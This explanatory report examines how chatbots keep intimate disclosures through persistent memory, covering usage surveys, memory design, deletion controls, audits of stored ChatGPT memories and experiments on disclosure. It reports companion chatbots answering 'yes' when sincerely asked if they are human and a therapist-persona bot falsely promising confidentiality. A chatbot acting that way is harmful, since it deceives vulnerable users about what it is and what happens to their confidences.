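# Consent and persistent memory when AI systems retain intimate disclosures

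## What does it mean for a chatbot to remember a confidence?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue the text it is given. Early versions of ChatGPT started every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but many chatbots now keep part of what people tell them and use it weeks or months later. This includes intimate disclosures, things a person would normally share only in confidence, such as diagnoses, sexual experiences and suicidal thoughts. People used to confide these to a friend, a doctor or a diary, and now often send them to a company's servers. Whether telling a chatbot something permits its maker to keep and use it is partly an ethical question and partly a legal one.

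### Assistants, companions and memory

Companies sell chatbots mainly as general assistants or as companions. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a tool for tasks such as drafting letters, explaining tax forms and writing code. A companion app, of which Replika and Character.AI are among the best known, is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner, mentor or confidant. The companion usually has a name and a personality, and it may stay in character even when a user sincerely wants to know what it is. In November 2026, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several platforms, "are you human?" Characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid answered yes, while the chatbot Pi replied that it was an AI.

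People confide in general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Someone using an assistant for a work email can start talking about a divorce in the same window, without having looked for a mental-health service. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, covers people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though the second figure is probably low because the pollsters first screened for users of general models. Concerns about confidences therefore apply beyond companion apps.

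The word "memory" also covers two different things. Before each reply, a language model reads text containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the newest message. It "remembers" that a user has a sister because that text still mentions her. When the user opens a new conversation, the text no longer includes the old one.

Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. The company stores it outside the model, and its software inserts some of it into the text the model reads next time. It may consist of saved memories, which are short written facts in a list the user can usually see and edit, or chat-history memory, which the software draws automatically from past conversations and which is usually harder to inspect. Products differ in how they select what to store. A company may also keep full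 transcripts of a user's conversations even when its chatbot can't recall any of them.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates run from 4% of adults to more than two-thirds, and much of that spread comes from what the pollsters asked and whom.

Pew Research Center's estimates are the most conservative. Its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five said they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

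The May 2026 Elon survey's figure is much higher, at 27% of adult internet users, because the Imagining the Digital Future Center counted anyone who had used a language model for any of seven purposes. The first purpose listed was amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings and 38% had wanted advice on personal matters, or about 9% and 10% of internet-using adults, which is in line with Pew's result. The outlier is a June 2025 global survey, cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five companion apps, in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. It would be unwise to rely on that figure, since no national survey of adults has found one close to it.

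British figures are less settled. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had tried a companion platform, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% went to them for personal or emotional support at least occasionally. Enock and Margetts warn that their volunteers, recruited online, are keener on the technology than the public is. In their sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an experiment with 2,028 UK adults, began with a survey in which 33% had turned to AI within the past year for company, social contact or emotional support, and 8% did so weekly. In that survey, the figure for AI built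 for companionship was 5%, compared with 68% for general-purpose systems. The two British results on dedicated apps therefore differ by a factor of four, and neither survey establishes which is more accurate.

Young people use chatbots this way more, and their use is growing. In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of these users, 63% had told nobody. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that a third had used AI as a companion.

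Companies' own logs give a different impression because they count conversations or messages instead of people. About 6% of the Claude conversations sampled for Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) were requests for advice about what to do in one's own life. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness and 12% concerned relationships. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, or more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day.

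The maker of the companion app Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) repeats this figure, which doesn't show how many were still active. Character.AI, another companion app, has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

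In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. The most common reason they gave was that they did not want to burden other people. Most were already in clinical care, so a shortage of therapists seems to be a secondary reason for this group. Some people tell chatbots things they keep from those whose job is to help them. One respondent in the Elon survey, who has bipolar II disorder, tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but withholds them from a therapist for fear of being hospitalized involuntarily. For people like this, the chatbot may hold the only record of what they disclosed.

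### One disclosure, four uses

In this invented case, Ruth has used a companion app for some months. One night, at about two o'clock, she tells it that she had a miscarriage the week before and that the depression she went through in her twenties has come back. She names her partner, Tom, and says he goes quiet whenever she tries to talk about it. The companion replies kindly, and after an hour she goes to sleep.

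Four things can now happen to what Ruth wrote. The company can keep it, which is called retention, even if the chatbot never consults the text again. The chatbot can recall it, perhaps by asking the next evening how she is feeling, or by leaving pregnancy out of a story it writes for her in the spring. This is personalisation, which means using what is known about a user to shape the answers, prompts or adverts she sees. The company can also use the conversation to train a model that will serve other people, and Ruth would probably never notice. Finally, her words can reach someone else, such as a court, a contractor, a thief or whoever buys the company.

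In practice, these uses don't always occur together. A user can switch memory off so that the companion never mentions the miscarriage again, while the company still stores the full conversation. A company can delete the conversation but keep a one-line note, "user recently had a miscarriage", which the chatbot continues to use. A company can also train a model on the conversation without the chatbot ever recalling it. Recall, training and passing on all require the company to have held something, at least for a while, but it can hold something without doing any of them.

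Consent to one use of a disclosure likewise doesn't imply consent to the others. Suppose Ruth wants the companion to know tomorrow what she told it tonight, so that she need not repeat it. She has accepted that the company must store something, but the one-line note would be enough, so her wish doesn't justify keeping the whole conversation for ten years. Nor does it justify using the conversation for training, which benefits the company and other users but mostly not her, and it justifies a sale even less. People already make this distinction elsewhere. A patient who watches her doctor take notes has agreed to the notes, but she would be astonished to learn that she had also agreed to their publication.

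A company can answer that Ruth accepted its terms when she signed up, and that the terms mentioned all four uses. If they did, she agreed to all four at once, months before she had anything to confide. Whether that agreement is valid consent depends on conditions such as whether she understood it and was free to refuse.

The chatbot itself may tell Ruth otherwise. In tests by two American consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones (2026) recounts this in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, citing a notice filed by state attorneys general. The company went into bankruptcy in October 2026 and has put users' private conversations up for sale or licence. Smalley reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office quotes a similar assurance from another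 exchange and calls the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" on selling chats. The chatbot was in no position to make such a promise, because a language model playing a therapist produces sentences that suit the part, and what it says does not control what the company does with its records. Ruth is dealing with both a character that sounds discreet and a business whose privacy policy she has probably not read.

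### Permission and the law

Consent, in everyday terms, is permission that makes acceptable what would otherwise be wrong, such as a surgeon cutting a patient or a visitor entering someone's home. It is always given to a particular person for a particular purpose, so a guest who is invited to sit in the kitchen does not have permission to read the letters in the desk.

Being aware of a risk is also different from giving permission. In the Elon group, 73% described themselves as open and honest with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private and confidential, so at least 42% are candid without much confidence that their secrets will be kept. A woman who walks home through a street where she knows thieves work has judged that getting home is worth the danger, but she has not given them her purse. Many people who confide in chatbots may have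 made a similar judgment, particularly those who feel they have nobody else to tell, and that judgment leaves open whether they have permitted anything.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. In Ruth's case, that is ordinarily the company behind the app. Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6, and consent is one of them. Article 9 forbids the use of special category data, which are data on health, sex life, religion and similar matters, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which is stricter than ordinary consent. The miscarriage and the depression are both health data, so a company relying on Ruth's permission would need her explicit consent.

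The idea of permission fits two parts of Ruth's case badly. First, the record names Tom and shows him in an unflattering light, but nobody has asked his permission. Second, the company may hold information that Ruth never disclosed. Its software could infer that she is lonely or sleeping badly from the time of her conversations, her tone and the subjects she keeps returning to. It is hard to see how someone could permit the use of an inference about herself that she does not know exists. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that data protection law developed around data collection, and that regulators now also need to ask which sensitive inferences a system has drawn, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to steer the user.

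Ruth wanted an answer that night, and perhaps wanted the companion to remember what she had said the next time they talked, a day later. The company needs a justification other than that wish to do anything more with her words.

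## How does a memory system choose what to keep, and what do the records contain?

Ruth's companion can ask after her the next evening only if the company's software has made a record of part of the conversation and shown it to the model again. This usually takes four steps. The software logs the conversation, a language model picks out facts or writes a summary, the software stores the result, and it later adds some of that to the text the model reads. Companies publish little about how their models choose what to keep. Most of what outsiders know concerns ChatGPT, because its users can download their data and donate it to researchers.

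### One sentence, from the log to the next conversation

A chat log can hold more than the user's words. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT account exports in which each message comes with a time, a conversation number and the name of the model that answered. Suppose Ruth typed, "I lost the baby last week, and Tom goes quiet whenever I try to talk about it," at two in the morning. A log like that would show the hour, although she never mentioned it.

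Next, a model selects what to keep. In the simplest design, it does this during the conversation. When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, the developer Willison (2024) found that the company had added a note-taking tool called "bio" to ChatGPT's standing instructions. The model could send the tool a short note, which the software would supply to the model in future conversations. A memory is therefore generated text, just as a reply is, and its content depends on the model's training and the wording of its instructions. Under a leaked copy of the later GPT-5 instructions, which Dash and colleagues cite, the model was to store what would be useful across conversations and to leave out trivia, short-lived facts and sensitive matters such as health, unless the user asked it to keep them. Ruth's sentence is hard to handle under those rules because her miscarriage is health information,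 but it is also the one thing a considerate companion would need to know tomorrow.

If the model does write a note, it might be "User had a miscarriage last week. User's partner is named Tom." It might also be "User's partner, Tom, is emotionally distant", which records a complaint made on a bad night as a fact about him.

Other systems make the selection later. The software passes a batch of past conversations to a model, which writes or revises a running summary. By reading conversations from several nights together, the model can connect things that Ruth never connected herself and produce a line such as "User is grieving and sleeping badly". A summary can also be updated as time passes, whereas a fixed note containing the words "last week" is out of date within days. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of its newest system, gives the example of a memory of a planned trip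 to Singapore, which the software rewrites in the past tense once the trip is over.

The software then stores the note or summary separately from the transcript, so there are now two records of the miscarriage.

The last step is to add some of this material to the model's input. If the store is a short list, the software can insert all of it every time, as ChatGPT did with its notes in 2024. If it covers years of conversation, the software has to search for passages related to the newest message and insert only those, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Claude's search of past chats works this way, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With the first method, the miscarriage is in the model's input even when Ruth asks for a lasagne recipe. The second would probably leave it out then, but include it when she asks what to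 take to a baby shower.

### How ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, and that September the company said ChatGPT would now tell users when it updated the list.

OpenAI made a larger change on 10 April 2025, when it added chat-history memory and ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the list. Paying users got it first, though Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the launch excluded the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, according to an update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

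After this change, ChatGPT could bring up a passing remark that had never been saved to the list. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how Willison asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume and got a picture that also included a "Half Moon Bay" sign. ChatGPT explained that Willison had mentioned being there before. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), Willison objected to the whole arrangement. The "dossier" was a summary that paying users could extract with a carefully worded prompt, which Schneier reprinted in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. The summary's headings included "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights" and "Helpful User Insights".

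OpenAI calls the background process that writes such summaries "dreaming". In June 2026 the company began rolling out a rebuilt version, along with a page where users can read the highlights and correct them. Zaman and Hoque (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that by September this memory summary had replaced the itemised list as the default, though users could switch back.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of October 2026, which vary by plan and region. Users may have separate settings for saved memories and chat history, and turning off the first also turns off the second. A list of "Sources" under an answer may show which chat, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI says the memory summary can leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and the sources may not include every factor that shaped the answer. Memory can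 also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, so it could include a diagnosis from a hospital's email that the user never mentioned in a chat.

A temporary chat creates no memories, although it can use existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalised kind at the start. A separate setting controls whether chats are used for training. Switching memory off doesn't end what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in "rare, high-risk situations". OpenAI doesn't define those situations on the page, but a message about suicide could plausibly be one.

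### Deleting a chat, deleting a memory and switching memory off

Suppose Ruth had told ChatGPT about the miscarriage instead of her companion app, and now wants it gone. Deleting the conversation would remove only one of the two records. OpenAI's help pages describe what each of her options does as follows.

| What Ruth does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The transcript | Any saved memory that came from it |
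| Deletes the saved memory | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The transcript |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing; ChatGPT should refer to it less | The original source |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT had drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The transcripts and the saved memories |

If she deletes only the saved memory, chat-history memory can pick up the miscarriage again from the transcript. Turning memory off doesn't delete her past chats, and if she turns it on again later, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. To remove every record of the miscarriage, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps.

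It is reasonable to have separate controls for deleting chats, deleting saved memories and turning off personalisation. A user may want to clear out old chats without losing the note that she is allergic to penicillin, or pause personalisation without destroying years of records. But a person who deletes a painful conversation most likely means to delete what it contained, and to do that she has to know that a second copy exists.

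### Claude, Gemini, Replika and others

Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free and paid users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University, and replaced its design in August. Memory is on by default for individual users. Claude now saves entries during the conversation and lists them by topic on a settings page, where users can read, edit or delete each one.

Claude differs from ChatGPT mainly in how it treats sensitive subjects. By default, it does not store information about health, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity or similar matters. Users can turn these subjects on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something about them. Turning them off again deletes what was saved. Anthropic says it offers the choice because some people may find it useful for Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive (quoted in Engadget's *Claude's memory now works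 across both chats and Cowork sessions*). Claude never saves a few kinds of information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. Under the default settings, Claude should therefore not record Ruth's miscarriage, but it could well record Tom's name, because Anthropic lists people in the user's life as ordinary context.

The August version gives users a list of entries they can edit, but its handling of deletion is weaker than the old version's. The old system wrote a summary every 24 hours, and deleting a chat automatically removed its contents from that summary. Now the entries remain after the user deletes the chat, as ChatGPT's saved memories do, and the user has to delete them one by one or reset the whole memory. "Pause", the other way to turn memory off, leaves all the entries in place.

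For most other products, the best evidence comes from an external test. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 personal facts each, ranging from favourite foods to blood type, bankruptcy and self-harm. In June and July 2026 they disclosed these facts to free accounts on five products that have memory on by default. They did so during ordinary tasks, without asking the chatbots to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats, left the memory alone, and compared what each memory page displayed with what the chatbot revealed when asked about one fact at a time. Finally, they deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked again.

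| Product | Facts visible on the memory page | Facts revealed on direct questions | Answers revealing the fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 27% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0% | 35% | 24% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude (before August) | 25% | 25% | under 1% |

Only Claude's memory page covered everything that direct questions revealed. Gemini displayed nothing, and the test accounts lacked the delete-all-memories option described in Google's documentation. Jarin and colleagues deleted the account's activity history instead, and direct questions then recovered nothing, so what users can see does not reliably indicate how well deletion works.

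The deletion figures may make ChatGPT look worse than it is. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete what it has drawn from past chats, so a test after two days can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The same delay may explain part of the gap between ChatGPT's memory page and its answers, since the researchers had also deleted the chats before making that comparison. The numbers are also unstable because the test used only two invented people. Copilot's 24% fell to 2% in a second round, in which the accounts had received the same facts through pasted text. Replika's figure is hard to interpret because Jarin and colleagues describe the deletion steps for the other four products but not for Replika. Still, the researchers recovered mental-health details, including self-harm, from this companion app after trying to erase them.

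Meta AI had a memory feature in early 2026 but dropped it during the study, so Jarin and colleagues left it out. They did not consider Character.AI.

### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

Two audits of donated data show what accumulates in ChatGPT's saved memories in real accounts, which tests with invented people can't show.

Dash and colleagues recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The audit covers 80 people who obtained copies of their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. Nearly three-quarters were men, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. The researchers collected 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 by finding each update the "bio" tool had recorded.

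The best-known result is that ChatGPT created 96% of these memories unprompted. The researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found one in only 84 cases (4%). This method can miss requests that use none of the terms, such as "From now on, call me Dr Okafor", and it might count a remark about storing potatoes as a request. Still, it would have to miss a very large number of requests for users to have asked for most of the memories.

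The audit also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label personal data as the GDPR defines it, and found it in 28% of the memories. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the figure is rough. A lawyer would expect a higher one, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a note in someone's account that they like bullet points. The 28% seems to be the share of memories with recognisably identifying details, such as a name or an occupation. Special category data appeared in 7% of the memories. Most of it concerned health, and 35% of participants had at least one memory about their health.

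A larger share, 52%, contained what Dash and colleagues call psychological information, meaning any reference to the user's desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or similar mental states. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all memories. Some entries were still intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions.

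Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including in earlier memories. They present this as the proportion of memories grounded in what users said, which is easy to misread. The note "User wants another baby" would score highly even if Ruth had written that she did not want another baby. In a more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and classified 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% probably came from uploaded files that weren't available to GPT-4o. Others were guesses, such as a note that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana".

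Zaman and Hoque's audit is larger and concentrates on health. It uses chat histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and over three-quarters were under 35. The histories run to February 2026. Of the donors, 766 had saved memories, which Zaman and Hoque grouped into 7,051 updates, one for each conversation that produced any. They searched for memory commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found them before 4.6% of the updates. The other 95% were automatic. This is close to the first audit's result, but both audits rely on keywords and would share any resulting bias.

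Their health figures need more care because two of them conflict. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, classified the 7,051 updates under instructions to assume that any symptom or drug mentioned was the user's own. It put 2,899 updates (41%) into a health category, but it also gave 5,760 (82%) the lowest risk score, which by definition meant that they contained no personal health data. At least 1,608 updates must therefore have received both labels. The likely cause is a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a medical question. This category accounts for 62% of the updates labelled as health disclosures, and the model may have applied it to any note about someone's job. The safer figure is 18%, which counts only the updates that scored above the lowest level.

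Zaman and Hoque's results don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk information. About 3.6% of conversations and about 3.6% of memory updates fell into the two highest risk levels. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

They are more persuasive about how the wording changes. One note, whose identifying details they altered, recorded that the user "undergoes outpatient medication-assisted treatment for opioid use disorder". The note doesn't show when this was true or what the user had wanted to know. Similarly, Ruth's fear at two in the morning that her depression had come back could become a note with no expiry date that reads "User has depression".

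In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counts the other people in the records, which neither audit does. The analysis apparently uses the same donations as Zaman and Hoque, and covers 12,112 separate memories from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled them in a few hours as a quick first pass, and Garimella warns that the results may contain mistakes. About 65% of the memories were mundane, such as a programming project or a taste for short answers. But 703 of them, from more than a quarter of the users, identified someone else, such as a spouse, child, colleague or doctor. Tom would be one of these people. Another 23 memories held medical details, in some cases a list of psychiatric drugs with the dose of each. A user skimming through notes about Python and meal plans could easily miss the sensitive entries.

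### OpenAI's claim that users are in control

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024, it told users, "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory." The announcement also said that ChatGPT could pick up details by itself, and that users could inspect them, delete them or turn memory off. The claim of control is consistent with a system that initiates 95% of its memories itself, if control means being able to inspect and delete them.

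The audits contradict two of OpenAI's more specific statements. In mid-2026, the company's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still described saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Its account of dreaming also describes the older system as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Hardly any of the memories in either audit followed such an instruction.

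The other statement is that OpenAI was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. In the first audit, 7% of the 2,050 memories, or roughly 140, contained special category data, but users made only 84 requests of any kind. Even if all 84 concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT stored at least 50 or so sensitive memories without being asked. The steering may have reduced the number, but it clearly did not stop ChatGPT from storing many of them.

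Users also need to know that a memory exists before they can review or delete it. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "Memory updated" notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something. Someone in Ruth's state is unlikely to be watching for it anyway.

Both audits cover the old list of saved memories, which differs from the newer system in several ways. OpenAI now describes memory more accurately, acknowledging on its October 2026 help page that ChatGPT may save details on its own and that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Users can also trace some answers back to their sources, which they couldn't do before. But automatic collection is now the purpose of the design, and OpenAI presents it as an advantage that users don't have to ask. By default, users see a summary that can omit things, whereas the old list showed each saved memory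 separately. Users deliberately added only a tiny share of what the old system stored, and that share has probably shrunk further.

Outsiders will find that hard to check. As far as Zaman and Hoque can tell, the data that users download from ChatGPT no longer includes the memory entries, so researchers can't repeat either audit on the new system by the same method.

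## Does being remembered make people disclose more?

The evidence suggests that a chatbot's memory changes what people go on to tell it, mainly because the chatbot keeps bringing up things it has stored. If Ruth's companion asks the next evening how she has been since the miscarriage, she will probably answer, and the software will log that answer too. It is less clear how much people also open up because they feel known.

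### Computers that confide first

Researchers knew long before chatbots had memory that people would confide in a computer that appeared to confide in them. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) ran two experiments on using computers to get intimate information from consumers. Disclosure depended on reciprocity, meaning whether information passed in both directions, and on the sequence of the exchange. The exchanges could also affect how people behaved in later dealings.

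*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a four-week study that Lee and colleagues first published in 2020. It compared chatbots that disclosed a lot, a little or nothing about their supposed lives and feelings. People disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that did so itself, and the effect lasted throughout the study. They also felt closer to it, although its disclosures were invented. Later the chatbot introduced a mental health professional, and people shared some of what they had written with that professional. Afterwards they confided in the chatbot as deeply as before.

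### Promising to remember and actually remembering

A chatbot with memory can start from something the user really said, so it doesn't need an invented past. CareCall, a South Korean service, calls socially isolated people for two or three minutes a week. Its first version kept nothing between calls. A later one stored summaries about health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets, which its language model used in the next call. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,252 call logs from 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the one without.

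People who used CareCall with memory gave more detail about their health, and they disclosed more as they received more calls that referred to earlier ones. They often found these calls personal and supportive, though some lost interest when CareCall kept asking about the same chronic illness, and some worried about privacy. This was a working service rather than a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Asking about a specific problem, such as a bad knee, would also be expected to draw out more detail about it.

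Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied what the chatbot told people about its memory and got a different result. Their 127 American participants had two short, scripted chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. The chatbot presented itself to half of them as a "friendly companion" that would remember them, and to the rest as a "friendly stranger" that would not. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.2 for the companion). When hobbies came first, the gap disappeared and people were keener to continue with the companion. The stranger received slightly longer answers overall (84 words against 71), but the difference was not statistically significant.

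These results are compatible because CareCall used what people had said to ask them follow-up questions, whereas the companion in the experiment mostly announced that it would remember and displayed the previous chat above the new one. A promise of memory doesn't seem to make people disclose more by itself, and it can make a first intimate conversation less comfortable. Cox and colleagues logged everything people typed to the "stranger" for debugging and word counts, but did not read it.

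### What companion users say about memory

For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps in February and March 2025. The eight men and seven women were aged 18 to 44, and ten used Replika as their main companion. Many began by sharing basic facts and moved on to more personal ones as the companion came to seem more human. Several said that its memory, emotional tone and constant presence made them feel seen or heard, which led some to share more than they had intended.

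One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, calling it "the very intelligent box that I put information into". The interviews took place before ChatGPT had chat-history memory, so that contrast may have weakened since.

These users wanted their companions to remember them. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it keeping too much. One was happy for the companion to share their history with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as if the character rather than the company decided where the data went.

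Participants protected themselves mainly by choosing what to type. Four used fake names, one used a separate email address, and others withheld photos, full names or social security numbers. One considered text safe to share because they believed nobody could trace it back to them. Some removed particular conversations from the companion's memory to control what information it had about them, but another participant suspected that the company kept a copy of anything deleted. That suspicion was reasonable, because researchers testing Replika in 2026 recovered mental-health details they had tried to erase.

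Interviews with fifteen engaged, current users can't establish how common any of this is, and they leave out people who quit after a bad experience. They also can't separate the effect of memory from the passage of time, since people also confide more in human friends over time. The precautions are informative despite these limits. A fake name hides one identifying detail, but the record can still fill up with the user's job, home town, disability and the number of children in the house.

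### An experiment with 300 simulated users

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) isolated the effect of memory by replacing people with a language model. They created 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes copied from one respondent to the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. The attributes included age, income, occupation, marital status, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played every user, making one everyday request to a chatbot in each of 80 sessions of up to ten turns.

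Four models served as the chatbot: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and the downloadable models Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. After every session, the chatbot's model summarised what the user had said and added the summary to a record. It did this whether memory was on or off, but the chatbot read the earlier summaries before replying only when memory was on. The users and their requests were identical in both versions, so any systematic difference between the records had to come from the conversations.

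Every five sessions, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Kaneko and colleagues call the weighted share it got right "empirical leakage":

$$\text{Leakage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{a} w_a\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{p,a}=y_{p,a}]$$

Here *N* is the number of users, *w*ₐ is the weight of attribute *a*, and the last term is 1 if the guess for person *p* matches the truth and 0 otherwise. "Undetermined" counts as a wrong answer. The weights add up to 1, and attributes that largely duplicate others get smaller weights, so that correctly guessing both personal and household income doesn't count twice.

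Suppose there were only three attributes: personal income, household income and disability. The two incomes overlap by one third on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither overlaps with disability. Each attribute's raw weight is 1 / (1 + its total overlap), which gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, 2.5, gives final weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the model guesses both of Ruth's incomes correctly but misses her disability, her score is 0.6. If it guesses only personal income and disability correctly for another user, that user's score is 0.7. Leakage for the pair is the average, 65%.

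After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. The gap was five to eight percentage points for each of the four models, and six points amounts to one or two extra attributes per person. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same records, it got more right in both conditions, and the average gap grew to 7.8 points.

Most of the leakage therefore happened without any recall. A model could correctly guess more than half of the weighted attributes from stored summaries of 80 ordinary conversations. Some of those guesses were easy, since a model needs no evidence to guess that an American has health insurance and will often be right. The difference between the two versions is therefore more informative than either total.

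The simulated users typed about an eighth fewer words per session when the chatbot remembered them, and early in the run the records made with memory sometimes revealed less than those made without it. The later gap came from what users said rather than how much they said, specifically from their responses to information the chatbot had already stored.

### How a hint becomes a fact

In one of the simulated conversations, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the summary recorded it. In a later session, the chatbot assumed this when giving advice. The user confirmed it and added a new detail, which went into the next summary.

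Kaneko and colleagues call it a "mention" when the chatbot refers to something about the user. The chatbot can state it, ask the user to confirm it, or presuppose it by giving advice that would suit only some people. In the second half of the run, 38.1% of the responses with memory contained a mention based only on information from an earlier session. After the chatbot's first reply, users gave the exact value of an attribute, such as their occupation, in 18.5% of their turns with memory and 12.1% without it.

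Their opening turns showed no such gap (21.2% and 20.5%), which supports the idea that the chatbot's replies caused the later difference. But the simulated user couldn't tell whether the chatbot had memory until it replied, so the opening turns could hardly have differed. The experiment can't test whether people open up because they feel known, which is what the companion users described.

The additional disclosures were mostly confirmations or more exact versions of things users had already hinted at, and the chatbot seldom opened new subjects. Users affirmed something the chatbot had proposed 3.0 times per 1,000 words with memory and 1.2 times without. Memory also raised the rate at which they gave an exact value for an attribute they had only hinted at before, from 0.7 to 1.5 per 100 turns. The rate barely changed for attributes they had never hinted at.

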